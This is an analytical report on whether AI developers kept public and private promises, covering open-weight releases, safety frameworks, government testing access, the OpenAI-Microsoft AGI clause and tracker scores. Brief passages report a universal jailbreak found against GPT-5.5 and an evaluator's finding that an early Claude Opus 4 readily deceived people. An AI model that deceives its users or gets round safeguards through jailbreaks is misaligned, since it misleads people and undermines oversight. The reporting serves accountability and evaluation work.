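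Google's practice since then has been mixed. It released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card in February 2026, but it had at first defended the updated Deep Think by citing evaluations of an older model. That defense was hard to accept because, according to Gallagher, the updated Deep Think scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for the older model. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after "a material increase in performance".

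Other companies have used labels to explain missing reports. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025, saying the model was "not a frontier model". xAI later made a similar argument when it exempted a coding model from its honesty limit. Some exemptions are reasonable, since a company can't write a long report on every minor update. But when a company announces an exemption only after someone notices the missing report, outsiders can't tell whether it already had a rule allowing the exemption.

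### What Altman told the Senate

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified under oath to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* contains at least four kinds of statement, only one of which is a promise.

The most quoted statement is a policy position. When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which reforms they would make if they were in charge, Altman said he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He would also require independent audits and make models pass specific safety tests before deployment. When Senator Lindsey Graham proposed a licensing agency, Altman said that OpenAI would be "enthusiastic about that". Wei and colleagues appropriately recorded OpenAI's support for licensing in their survey of what companies wanted governments to do.

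Altman testified to the Senate again on 8 May 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee. Fortune (2025) called his audience "largely friendly and deferential". According to Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, he said it would be "disastrous" to require developers to have their systems vetted before release. Asked about having the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, set standards for AI, he replied: "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He said he favoured "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

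Altman's change of position can be partly defended. In 2023 he had told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for much more powerful future systems and wasn't needed for what models could do at the time, so he could have opposed licensing for the models of 2025 without contradicting himself. But he had also given Senator Jon Ossoff examples of where the licensing threshold might be, such as a model that could help create novel biological agents. In the month of the second hearing, Anthropic turned on its stronger protections against biological and chemical weapons. At least one of OpenAI's closest rivals was no longer far from the threshold Altman had suggested, and the proposal he now called disastrous resembled his own earlier one.

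It is fair to call this a reversal, but Altman did not break a promise, because he never said that OpenAI would apply for a licence or keep supporting one. A tracker can record both positions with their dates, so that nobody relies on the older one, but leave them out of the fulfilment rate.

Kennedy asked whether Altman made a lot of money, and Altman answered, "I get paid enough for health insurance. I have no equity in OpenAI." This was a statement of fact, true or false on the day he made it, rather than a promise. *Sam Altman says he doesn't need equity in $27 billion OpenAI* (Robison, 2023) reported that he gave the same account a month later and said he already had "enough money".

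OpenAI's web page on its corporate structure has said that Altman held no equity directly. His only interest was indirect, through a fund at Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, which had made a small investment in OpenAI before he worked there full-time. His answer to Kennedy was therefore incomplete, and a critic can fairly ask why he left this out, though the stake is much smaller than founders usually hold. But he told Kennedy nothing about the future, so he would not have broken his word to the Senate by accepting shares later.

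Altman also described past practice when he said that OpenAI had spent "well over six months" testing and preparing GPT-4 after training it. A year later, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o in one week. Altman had not offered six months as a standard for later models, though the one-week tests would have disappointed anyone who took it as one.

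The clearest promise at the hearing was a small one, made to a known recipient. Altman had mentioned that OpenAI could supply a long list of other dangerous capabilities worth testing for. After he finished outlining his reforms, Kennedy asked him to send "that information", and Altman replied, "We will do that." The Senate published Altman's written answers to senators' later questions, but a list sent to one senator's office need not appear there or anywhere else. The status is "cannot be verified", although Kennedy's staff could probably check quickly whether the list arrived.

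### Promises to open a model

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and run it. A promise to do this is among the easiest to check, because the files are either available or not.

On 31 March 2025, Sam Altman posted that OpenAI would release "a powerful new open-weight language model with reasoning in the coming months", its first since GPT-2 in 2019. In June he told people to expect it later in the summer. In July he said OpenAI was delaying the launch, planned for the following week, to run more safety tests, and he gave no new date. He added that a company can't take weights back once it has published them. On 5 August OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a licence that allows commercial use.

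OpenAI kept this promise. It released the model a little over four months later, which fits "the coming months" and also met the June forecast. The promise was worded loosely enough that none of the delays broke it. Altman announced each delay before the expected date passed and gave a reason for the last one, so people waiting for the model did not have to guess what had happened.

Less than three weeks later, Musk made a similar promise with a clearer deadline. The Daily Star's *Musk says xAI open sources Grok 2.5* (2025), dated 24 August, quotes his post that "Grok 3 will be made open source in about 6 months," which meant late February 2026. On 8 February, someone asked Musk on X about making Grok 3 openly available, and he answered "Yes". TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) treated this reply as fulfilling the pledge, but Musk had only repeated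 the promise, without giving a date.

xAI does not seem to have released Grok 3's weights. Daily News' *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3* reported that the model was still closed about a year after the promise, and mentioned no explanation from xAI. That page only summarises a Reddit discussion, so it is weak evidence. But many people would have noticed the release of such a well-known model, and in early December 2026 the only main Grok models with public weights still appear to be Grok-1 and Grok 2.5. "About 6 months" might mean eight or nine, but it can't reasonably mean the more than fifteen that have passed, so the status is "broken". If xAI publishes the weights later, the status becomes "kept late".

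An outsider would also have to decide what "open source" means. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* describes the licence for Grok 2.5, whose files are named Grok 2. Research and non-commercial use is free, commercial users must follow xAI's guidelines, and nobody may use the model to develop or train other large AI models. One engineer quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* called some of the terms "anti-competitive". The European Open Source AI Index (2026) found no training code and noted that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of "open source", does not recognise the licence.

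Musk called Grok 2.5 "open source" in the same post, so the fairest reading is that he promised to release Grok 3 on the same terms. Doing so would keep the promise, even though many programmers wouldn't call those terms open source. OpenAI avoided this dispute by promising an "open-weight" model.

Musk had kept two earlier promises of the same kind. On 11 March 2024 he announced that xAI would open Grok-1 within a week, and the company did so six days later. When xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, he said that it would open Grok 2 in the coming months, and it did so about six months later. Tracking only the Grok 3 promise would make his record look worse than the evidence supports, while stopping in August 2025 would have made it look better.

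Late or missing weights are common enough that Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) has a separate category for "Weights promised, not shipped" in a chart of the ten highest-scoring models on 1 September 2026.

### xAI's safety framework and its users' code

xAI was also late with its safety framework, which was due under the Seoul commitments by the AI summit of February 2025. According to Gallagher, xAI published a draft that month which consisted largely of placeholders, and followed it with a more complete version in August, six months after the deadline. The status is "kept late". One could argue that the draft met the deadline, but a framework has to set out at what point risks become intolerable, and a document full of placeholders can't do that.

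The delay mattered because xAI kept releasing models in the meantime. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, contrasted the release with Musk's warnings that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. When a company publishes its safety framework late, outsiders have no company standard for judging the models it releases before then.

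A year later, on 14 July 2026, a researcher reported that Grok Build, xAI's tool for programmers, had been uploading users' entire codebases to the company's cloud storage. The uploads included access keys and files that users had told the tool not to open, and they continued even when users had switched off the setting that let xAI use their data to improve its models. xAI disabled the uploads the same day, and Musk promised to delete the data it had collected, though outsiders can check only in part whether he kept that promise.

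Within days xAI published the tool's source code, and Willison (2026) reviewed it with an AI coding assistant. He found remnants of the code that had uploaded everything, which now seemed to be disabled. Outsiders have decent evidence that the uploading stopped but none about whether xAI deleted the data, because the tool's code can't show what remains on the company's servers. xAI could have an independent examiner confirm the deletion, but until it publishes evidence of that kind, the status is "cannot be verified".

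### What separates the kept from the broken

| Promise | Deadline as worded | What outsiders can see | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk: open Grok-1 (March 2024) | One week | The release | Kept, in six days |
| Musk: open Grok 2 (February 2025) | The coming months | The release | Kept, in about six months |
| OpenAI: release an open-weight model (March 2025) | "In the coming months" | The release | Kept, in four months |
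| Musk: open Grok 3 (August 2025) | "About 6 months" | Whether the weights are available | Broken so far |
| Google: report on significant new models | None | The report, but not the tests behind it | Kept late for Gemini 2.5 Pro, if reports are due at release |
| Google: explain the part outsiders play in testing | None | Whatever Google discloses | Partly kept for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| xAI: publish a safety framework | The February 2025 summit | The document | Kept late, by six months |
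| Musk: delete uploaded code (July 2026) | None | Only that the uploading stopped | Cannot be verified |
| Altman: send Kennedy a list (May 2023) | None | Nothing, unless someone publishes it | Cannot be verified |

Nine promises are too few to estimate how often AI developers keep public promises. The sample is also skewed, since most of the nine are on record only because journalists, campaigners or users already cared about them, and five come from Musk or his company. Comparing them still casts doubt on some common beliefs about what makes a company keep its word.

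A deadline does more to help outsiders judge whether a company has kept a promise than to make the company keep it. Musk kept a promise with a one-week deadline and broke one with a six-month deadline, while two promises with no firmer date than "the coming months" were both kept. This is partly because loose promises are easier to keep. OpenAI could have taken twice as long and still argued that it had kept its word. Musk's "about 6 months" let anyone see by the spring of 2026 that Grok 3 was overdue, which would otherwise still be in dispute.

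Defining the promised action precisely matters at least as much as specifying the date. The Google dispute was about what counts as a release, and a one-sentence definition would have prevented most of it. Transformer's 2024 article on the White House commitments gives another example. The companies had promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, but the reward programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks. Zach Stein-Perlman, the researcher behind AI Lab Watch, said the wording was so vague that even a programme with such gaps "arguably complies".

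Cost probably explains some of the difference, though it is hard to measure from outside. Sending a senator a list costs almost nothing. Giving away a model may cost less than it appears to, because the model may already be out of date and the release can bring benefits. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) describes how the Chinese developer Moonshot AI ran out of computing capacity for its popular Kimi K3 model within days. Releasing the weights could let other organisations run the model on their own machines.

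Commercial cost does not obviously explain the Grok 3 case, because xAI had already released two newer generations when it opened Grok 2.5, and by February 2026 newer models had also superseded Grok 3. SpaceX had bought xAI less than a week before Musk's "Yes", and a new owner may see less reason to give a model away. That is a guess, which xAI could confirm or correct by giving its reasons.

These promises could be scored because they were public, but publicity did not guarantee that companies kept them, as the missing Grok 3 weights show. Publicity seems to work best when someone keeps asking. Google did not tell a journalist in April 2025 whether the British institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it answered on the day that 60 parliamentarians complained in public. xAI stopped uploading its users' code within hours of a researcher's report. By contrast, the person who asked Musk about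 Grok 3 in February 2026 got a one-word answer, and two weeks before the promise was due, some of the press reported it as kept.

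## What became of promises made in private, in emails, investor talks and partnership terms?

When a company makes a promise in a meeting or a contract, an outsider first has to establish that the promise exists and how it was worded. The evidence is usually a leak, a lawsuit or one party's memory. By contrast, nobody disputes that Musk promised to open Grok 3, because anyone can read his post.

Leaks often come from people with a grievance or something to gain. Lawsuits produce original documents, but only those that bear on the dispute. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, made public the founders' early emails and many of the more than 200 documents that GeekWire reviewed on Microsoft's dealings with OpenAI. People often misremember exact wording, and a listener who hoped for a firm promise may remember a vague one as firm. Like press coverage, these sources are all more likely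 to reveal broken promises than kept ones.

An outsider should therefore grade the evidence that a promise existed separately from the evidence that the company broke it. In the table, evidence is "strong" if outsiders can read the original document or the company has confirmed the point. It is "moderate" if several people's accounts agree, or if one side stated the point publicly and the other did not object. It is "weak" if it consists of a single account or conflicting accounts.

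| Private promise | Evidence that it existed | Evidence that the company broke it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic: "early or priority access" for Britain (June 2023) | Moderate | Weak |
| Companies at Bletchley Park: let Britain test models before release (November 2023) | Strong for a "shared ambition", weak for a firm undertaking | Moderate for early 2024, if the undertaking was firm |
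| OpenAI: let Britain's testers check the final safeguards of GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | None | Not applicable, though the testers could not check them |
| Anthropic: not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities (about 2022) | Moderate for an assurance, weak for a firm promise | Strong on the strictest version, weak on looser ones |
| OpenAI and Microsoft: keep artificial general intelligence out of Microsoft's licence (2019) | Strong | None, because the partners rewrote the term before it applied |
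| Google: set up an ethics board for DeepMind (2014) | Moderate | Weak |
| AI developers: give independent evaluators access | Weak, because most terms are confidential | None |

### Access for Britain's testers

British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the first of these promises in June 2023, when he said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had promised "early or priority access" to their models for safety research, according to DailyAI's *UK Secures Access to Models from OpenAI, DeepMind, and Anthropic* (2023). TIME reports that at a meeting before the summit, Sunak got each of the company leaders present to agree to a stricter promise to give access before release, so that a new government task force could test the models for dangers. A company that waited until launch day to give "priority access" could keep the promise Sunak announced but would break the one TIME describes.

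In November the companies and governments met at Bletchley Park and agreed a text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). It names leaders from Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. They recognised the importance of collaborating on tests and expressed a "shared ambition" to put the session's conclusions into practice. The text says that tests should take place both before and after deployment, but it does not commit any company to handing over a model. It also links a government's role in testing mainly to models developed in its own country, which for Britain meant mostly those of Google DeepMind, which is based in London.

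Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, described the same session much more boldly, announcing a "landmark agreement" to "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". He also welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen Britain's "privileged access" to their models. The UK government kept closer to the text in its press release, saying that the companies and governments had agreed that governments have a role in seeing that external testing happens. Anyone who heard only the speech would have expected British testers to see each major model before the public did.

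In April 2024 Politico reported that this had mostly not happened. According to a summary in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, only Google DeepMind had given the new AI Safety Institute its models before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had just released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public. Asked about this, its co-founder Jack Clark said that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Meta's Nick Clegg objected to making companies satisfy a separate tester in every country, and said that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

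Neither of them denied that there had been an agreement, and some observers took this as a sign that the companies had made one. A company that had promised nothing could easily have answered a damaging story by saying so, but that would have meant contradicting a prime minister in public, which may not have seemed worth it to correct one article. At least one person who follows the companies reported hearing privately, from people at the institute and at one of the developers, that Politico was wrong and that Google DeepMind was not alone in sharing models. They said they could not explain further because the details concerned unreleased models. Confidentiality about unreleased models therefore also makes it hard for a company to prove that it kept its word.

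The companies probably did agree to something at Bletchley, but the published text contains no specific commitment that they could have broken. Politico's finding is roughly what one would expect under the text's narrow wording, since the only company that gave access was the one based in Britain. Under Sunak's wording, Anthropic's handling of Claude 3 broke the agreement.

Practice improved quickly after that. Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, and OpenAI did the same with o1 later that year. In September 2025, *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) described OpenAI and Anthropic as building closer relationships with testing bodies, while civil society groups worried about Google DeepMind. They had some reason to, since TIME had reported the month before that Google did not give the institute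 Gemini 2.5 Pro until after its public release. Google DeepMind had looked best in 2024, so a single year's record is a poor guide to whether a company will give access the next time.

### GPT-5.5 and the version that ships

The version of a model that a company shares for testing before release may not be the version it releases. In April 2026 the institute, by then called the AI Security Institute, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch and found it the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks. It could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the institute estimated would take an expert 20 hours. OpenAI released a version to the public anyway, relying on safeguards that block dangerous requests from everyone except people it has vetted.

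According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, one that works on any topic, in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every serious hacking jailbreak they had verified. But the institute could not run the tests it needed to check that final version itself.

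There is no public evidence that OpenAI promised the institute a second round of testing, so this can't be counted as a broken promise. A government body tested the model before release, which is what the Bletchley text envisages and arguably what Sunak described. Transformer objects that OpenAI had no obligation to let the institute confirm the repair or to act on its findings. That objection is about how little companies have promised, which a fulfilment rate does not measure.

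The gap matters because a company normally keeps adjusting safeguards until launch, especially after a tester finds a hole. A promise to give testers "the model" some weeks earlier therefore leaves the most important version without independent testing. OpenAI also monitors requests and bans suspicious accounts, and its updated safeguards may well have worked, as Transformer accepts, but outsiders had to rely on the company's word for that.

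### What Anthropic told its early backers

Several people say that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, assured them in the company's early days that it would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. The idea was that Anthropic would build powerful models so that it could study their dangers, while avoiding releases that would make rivals hurry. No document containing this assurance has become public. The evidence consists of recollections:

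- Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who invested early in Anthropic, came away believing that it had a commitment not to "meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The post in which he discussed this has since disappeared, though other people quoted it.
- The pseudonymous writer Gwern recalled a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022. On this account, Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for research, but release only "second-best" ones and wait for somebody else to move first.
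- Nishad Singh, a former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which also invested early, reportedly had the same impression as Moskovitz. That comes from a critic of Anthropic, not from Singh directly.

Anthropic employees have given mixed accounts of whether the company committed to holding back. Some said that this was never an explicit commitment and was closer to a description of the company's priorities at the time. One who had known the community since before Anthropic existed had barely heard of the idea until Claude 3 came out, while another said that it was widespread in 2022.

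Anthropic's own writing supports the recollections of Amodei's assurance but doesn't settle how firm it was, because it states an intention rather than a promise. In March 2023 the company wrote that it aimed "to be thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities". It said it had finished training the first Claude in spring 2022, had used it first for safety research, and had begun deploying it once the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller.

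For a while, Anthropic's releases were also consistent with the assurance. Claude 2 was clearly weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. This is limited evidence that Anthropic was holding back, because a company trying its hardest and falling short would have released the same model.

In March 2024 Anthropic announced that the Claude 3 family set "new industry benchmarks across a wide range of cognitive tasks", and that the largest model, Opus, outperformed its peers on most common tests. If Amodei had promised to release only second-best models, Anthropic broke that promise by its own account. If he had promised not to *meaningfully* advance the frontier, whether Anthropic broke the promise is debatable, since GPT-4 was a year old by then and a defender could say that a modest lead over it did not change the race much. If he had only described the company's priorities, the release did not break a promise.

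The first question is therefore how firm the assurance was. The three recollections of it are less independent than they seem. Gwern spoke up only after Moskovitz's view was public, and said that everyone else seemed to have the same impression. People who discuss a memory tend to converge on one version of it. But Gwern's account has a date and details that Moskovitz's lacks, and Moskovitz had invested in the company, so he had good reason to listen carefully.

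Some people doubt that Amodei could have made such a promise, since few investors would fund a plan to sell an inferior product. According to an investor's paraphrase of Anthropic's pitch, Amodei also hoped for a lead that nobody could close. But he could have made the promise and still hoped for that lead if Anthropic meant to keep its best models for internal use and let its public products trail competitors'.

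Uncertainty about what Amodei said should lower an outsider's confidence that Anthropic broke a promise. Suppose an outsider thinks it 50% likely that he gave the strict version, 30% likely that he gave the "meaningfully" version, and 20% likely that he promised nothing. Suppose also that the outsider thinks Claude 3 had a 95% chance of breaking the strict version and a 40% chance of breaking the "meaningfully" version. The chance that Anthropic broke a promise is then about 60% (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.4). These numbers are invented, and someone who trusts the employees' accounts more would get a lower figure. But someone who looks only at the Claude 3 announcement, without asking what Amodei said, will feel about 95% sure.

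Critics argue that the answer hardly matters, because Anthropic should at least have corrected a major investor's misunderstanding. Companies can't be expected to rebut every rumour, but this was an early investor's belief about Anthropic's central strategy. If Anthropic's policy did change, the company could have said so when it launched Claude 3, which would have put the change on record with a date and reasons, as it did with its 2026 changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy.

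Later events don't resolve the matter. Anthropic's models have repeatedly been among the best on the market since 2024, which the strict version would not allow. But in April 2026, Anthropic was withholding its Mythos model from the public because of the model's hacking abilities when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which Transformer judged similar or slightly worse at carrying out an attack. That looks a lot like what Gwern described. It shows Anthropic was willing to hold back a leading model when it saw a specific danger, which is a narrower policy than the one its early backers remember.

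### The clause about artificial general intelligence

The agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft is much better documented, because both companies described it in public and a court case later exposed the original. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a loose term for AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", so that AGI itself would stay outside the deal. The contract binds the two partners, so it is not an informal commitment between them. But OpenAI also told the public, with whom it had no contract, that the clause was a reason to believe no single company would profit from AGI.

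OpenAI said the board of its controlling nonprofit would decide when the company had reached AGI, and that any AGI system would then be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft" (quoted in Goldman, 2024, *Are Microsoft and OpenAI becoming full-on frenemies?*).

According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, which relays reporting by The Information, the partners added a second test to the contract in 2023, called "Sufficient AGI". Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that its AI was *capable* of generating the maximum profits that investors were due, which for Microsoft alone were $92 billion at the time. Microsoft had to approve the method for working out whether the AI could earn that much. The public knew that OpenAI's board would make the decision, but not that Microsoft had a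 say in how the board applied this test.

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how this came out. The Information described the profit test in December 2024 and put the total for OpenAI's earliest investors at about $100 billion. The 36-page contract from 2019 became public only as an exhibit in Musk's case against Altman. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". That is almost word for word the definition in OpenAI's public charter, so on this point the private terms matched what the company had told the public.

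The promise was hard to check even when the definition was known. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* cites Google researchers who pointed out in 2023 that the test was neither concrete nor easy to observe. It is unclear how to measure whether a system outperforms people at most valuable work before anyone has deployed it widely, or what to conclude if laws slow its use. The profit test relied instead on an estimate of future profits, which is a number but is just as open to dispute.

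By 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft were in conflict over the clause. OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure its business. Microsoft wanted the clause removed and, The Decoder reports, used its veto over the restructuring as leverage. The two discussed a compromise that would have replaced AGI with "artificial superintelligence", a more distant threshold.

OpenAI (2025) announced the outcome on 28 October. OpenAI could still declare that it had reached AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the claim. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI could previously make that decision alone. Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and included models developed after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified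 AGI.

The panel helped anyone trying to check the promise, because it took the decision away from a company with billions of dollars at stake. The extension to 2032 changed the substance more. Microsoft would have lost access to AGI-level systems under the terms that Goldman quoted, but the new terms would let it keep access for years after OpenAI built one. The announcement described the agreement as one that "preserves key elements" of the partnership, which was true of Microsoft's exclusive rights before AGI but not of its exclusion afterwards.

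On 27 February 2026, in a joint statement about new funding and partners, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced another rewrite of the contract. Its payments to Microsoft would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and Microsoft's licence would continue through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Willison concluded from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause was dead, and The Verge agreed. The April rewrite didn't break the February statement, which described the contract as it stood and promised nothing about the future, but anyone who took "unchanged" as a sign of stability would have been wrong within two months.

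Nobody broke the AGI clause. OpenAI never declared that it had reached AGI, so the clause never took effect. Both partners agreed to the changes and announced them, so the status is "openly changed". But Microsoft and the public, the two recipients of the promise, fared very differently. Microsoft had a veto and used it to get better terms. The public had been told that Microsoft would not have access to AGI, and it learned of each change on the day the companies announced it. The outcome is a little different from what OpenAI had described to the public. Microsoft will probably have access to any AGI that OpenAI builds before 2033, but OpenAI can now offer the same technology to others.

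### Google's ethics board for DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, and almost none of the terms are public. The Information reported at the time that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board as part of the deal. In 2017 The Guardian was still asking who sat on it, and Google would not publish the names. The Economist reported in 2019 that the two companies had signed an agreement to put any AGI DeepMind built under the board's control.

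If that report is right, Google's promise resembled OpenAI's clause, since both tried to keep a future technology out of a large company's ordinary commercial control. The evidence that Google made some such promise is fairly good, because separate reports years apart agree on it and Google did not deny it. There is only poor evidence about whether Google kept it, because the board's members and decisions are secret, and outsiders couldn't tell a board that was working well from one that had stopped meeting.

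Whether a private promise is kept probably depends more on the recipient's position than on the secrecy. OpenAI and Microsoft remained separate companies, with their own lawyers and a reason to hold each other to the contract. DeepMind's founders received Google's promise as owners of an independent company and then became Google employees. People who sell a company can't easily enforce the buyer's promises once they work for the buyer. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended years of talks in which DeepMind sought more independence.

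### What independent evaluators can disclose

AI developers also make private promises to the outside organisations that test their models. The best known of these evaluators are METR, which measures what models can do on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks for deception. A developer and an evaluator have to agree on how long the evaluator can use a model, which version it gets, whether it can see the model's reasoning, and what it may publish. The public mostly learns of these terms when either side chooses to mention them in a report.

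Some partnership terms have become public. OpenAI disclosed at GPT-4's launch in March 2023 that the team that later became METR had been unable to fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks) and had not tested the version OpenAI released. Britain's institute ran into the same gap three years later with GPT-5.5. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR wrote that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. METR added that this was not true of the other reports on its website.

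Such an approval clause doesn't mean that OpenAI changed METR's conclusions. Evaluators accept confidentiality partly because it gets them more sensitive information, and METR gave that as the reason for the review. METR was right to disclose the clause, because readers who know about it can take it into account.

Confidentiality prevents outsiders from comparing the access an evaluator got with the access a developer promised. If a developer promises four weeks and gives two, the published report may mention only the two. An evaluator that complains also risks losing access to the next model, so the absence of complaints is weak evidence that developers keep these promises.

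Some unwelcome findings become public. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Apollo had advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because of how readily it deceived people. Anthropic trained the model further before releasing it. Outsiders cannot know how often developers have received similar advice and kept it private.

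## Who keeps track of AI companies' promises, and what have they found?

Evaluators often know what a developer promised them but can't talk about it, so outsiders, including academics, nonprofits and campaigners, do most of the tracking from public documents. Most of them follow multi-company pledges and safety frameworks, because these have a fixed text and a known list of companies. AI Lab Watch and the campaign group ControlAI have made the main attempts to collect promises made elsewhere, but neither collection looks up to date as of December 2026.

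### Turning a pledge into a score

The most detailed check is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani. They scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on phrases from the text, for a total of 480 scores. A company got a point only if it had itself published enough evidence by 31 December 2024. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count.

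Two of the researchers scored every case separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The team calls 76% substantial agreement, but two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. The team attributes much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

The commitments don't define success, so the researchers had to write their own rules for judging it. One indicator is whether a company shares information with governments. Under the rule in the full version of the paper, a company must share non-public safety information through a lasting arrangement. Senate testimony doesn't count because the companies didn't initiate it and it isn't ongoing. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed, because they agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, examine their models.

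Another indicator is whether a company limits access to model weights to staff who need it for their jobs. Restricting access to data or code is not enough. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir each scored a point. Anthropic scored zero because its safety framework described tools for managing access without specifying that they protected the weights. That score reflects only what Anthropic had published and doesn't show that every Anthropic employee could copy Claude.

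OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with 13%. The average was 53%, compared with 52% in the first version of the paper. The companies did worst on securing model weights. The paper's summary gives an average of 17% in this area and lists eleven companies with zero, including Palantir. But the researchers also published every individual score, and that table gives Palantir all three points, which makes the average 23% and leaves ten companies with zero.

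The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing business better. Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, correlates with the scores even more closely than signing date does. Six of the July signatories (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) belonged to it and averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection, did not belong and scored 37%, lower than most of the September group. The six members also have the most to report and plenty of people to write the reports, so the scores don't show that signing early or joining the forum made a company keep its word.

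Some of the points are generous. Eight companies got full points by default for marking AI-generated content because they had no models that produce audio or images. Leaving out those 32 points lowers the overall average from 53% to 50%. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. They chose to credit a constructive step even if the company was also doing something that worked against the same goal.

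In other cases the method probably understates what companies did. Google scored zero for sharing information with governments, although Politico reported that Google DeepMind was giving Britain's testers its models before release. Adobe got 19 zeros, and the researchers explained ten of them only by saying they found no relevant evidence. A zero can mean that a company broke a commitment or that it published too little for anyone to tell, so the 53% is closer to a lower bound than to a fulfilment rate.

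A tracker could instead ask the companies what they did. *MIT Technology Review* tried this in 2024, on the first anniversary of the White House commitments. All of the first seven signatories except Inflection replied, according to Wang and colleagues. The magazine found evidence of progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on sharing information and public reporting. Companies can describe unpublished work in such replies, but outsiders then have to trust their descriptions. Wang and colleagues sometimes disagreed with the companies' own accounts of how they had met the commitments. Salesforce, for instance, cited a programme that rewards people who report security flaws but did not specify that it covered the company's AI systems.

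In February 2024 a group of technology companies signed an accord in Munich to combat deceptive AI content in that year's elections. After the elections, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, compared the accord with what the signatories had disclosed. It too struggled to judge from the disclosures how well the promised measures had worked, because the accord had no common reporting standard and no independent check.

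None of these three exercises was designed to continue. The scores for the White House commitments stop at the end of 2024, when OpenAI's flagship model was o1, so they don't show how the same companies behave now.

### Grading by a panel of experts

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more current. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes it twice a year. For the fourth edition, in July 2026, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. All but two of the indicators come from the previous edition, so readers can follow a company over time.

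Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 that equals a C+, and the Index lists its grade as C in one place and C+ in another. Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral failed. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) led with Anthropic's first place, but a ranking like this doesn't show whether any company kept its promises.

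That is because the Index mostly grades practices, such as how a company tests its models. A small group of indicators covers voluntary cooperation, including whether a company has honoured the Seoul commitments, whether it answered the institute's survey, and whether it endorsed a statement the institute organised in October 2025. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company can do badly on the last two indicators without breaking a promise.

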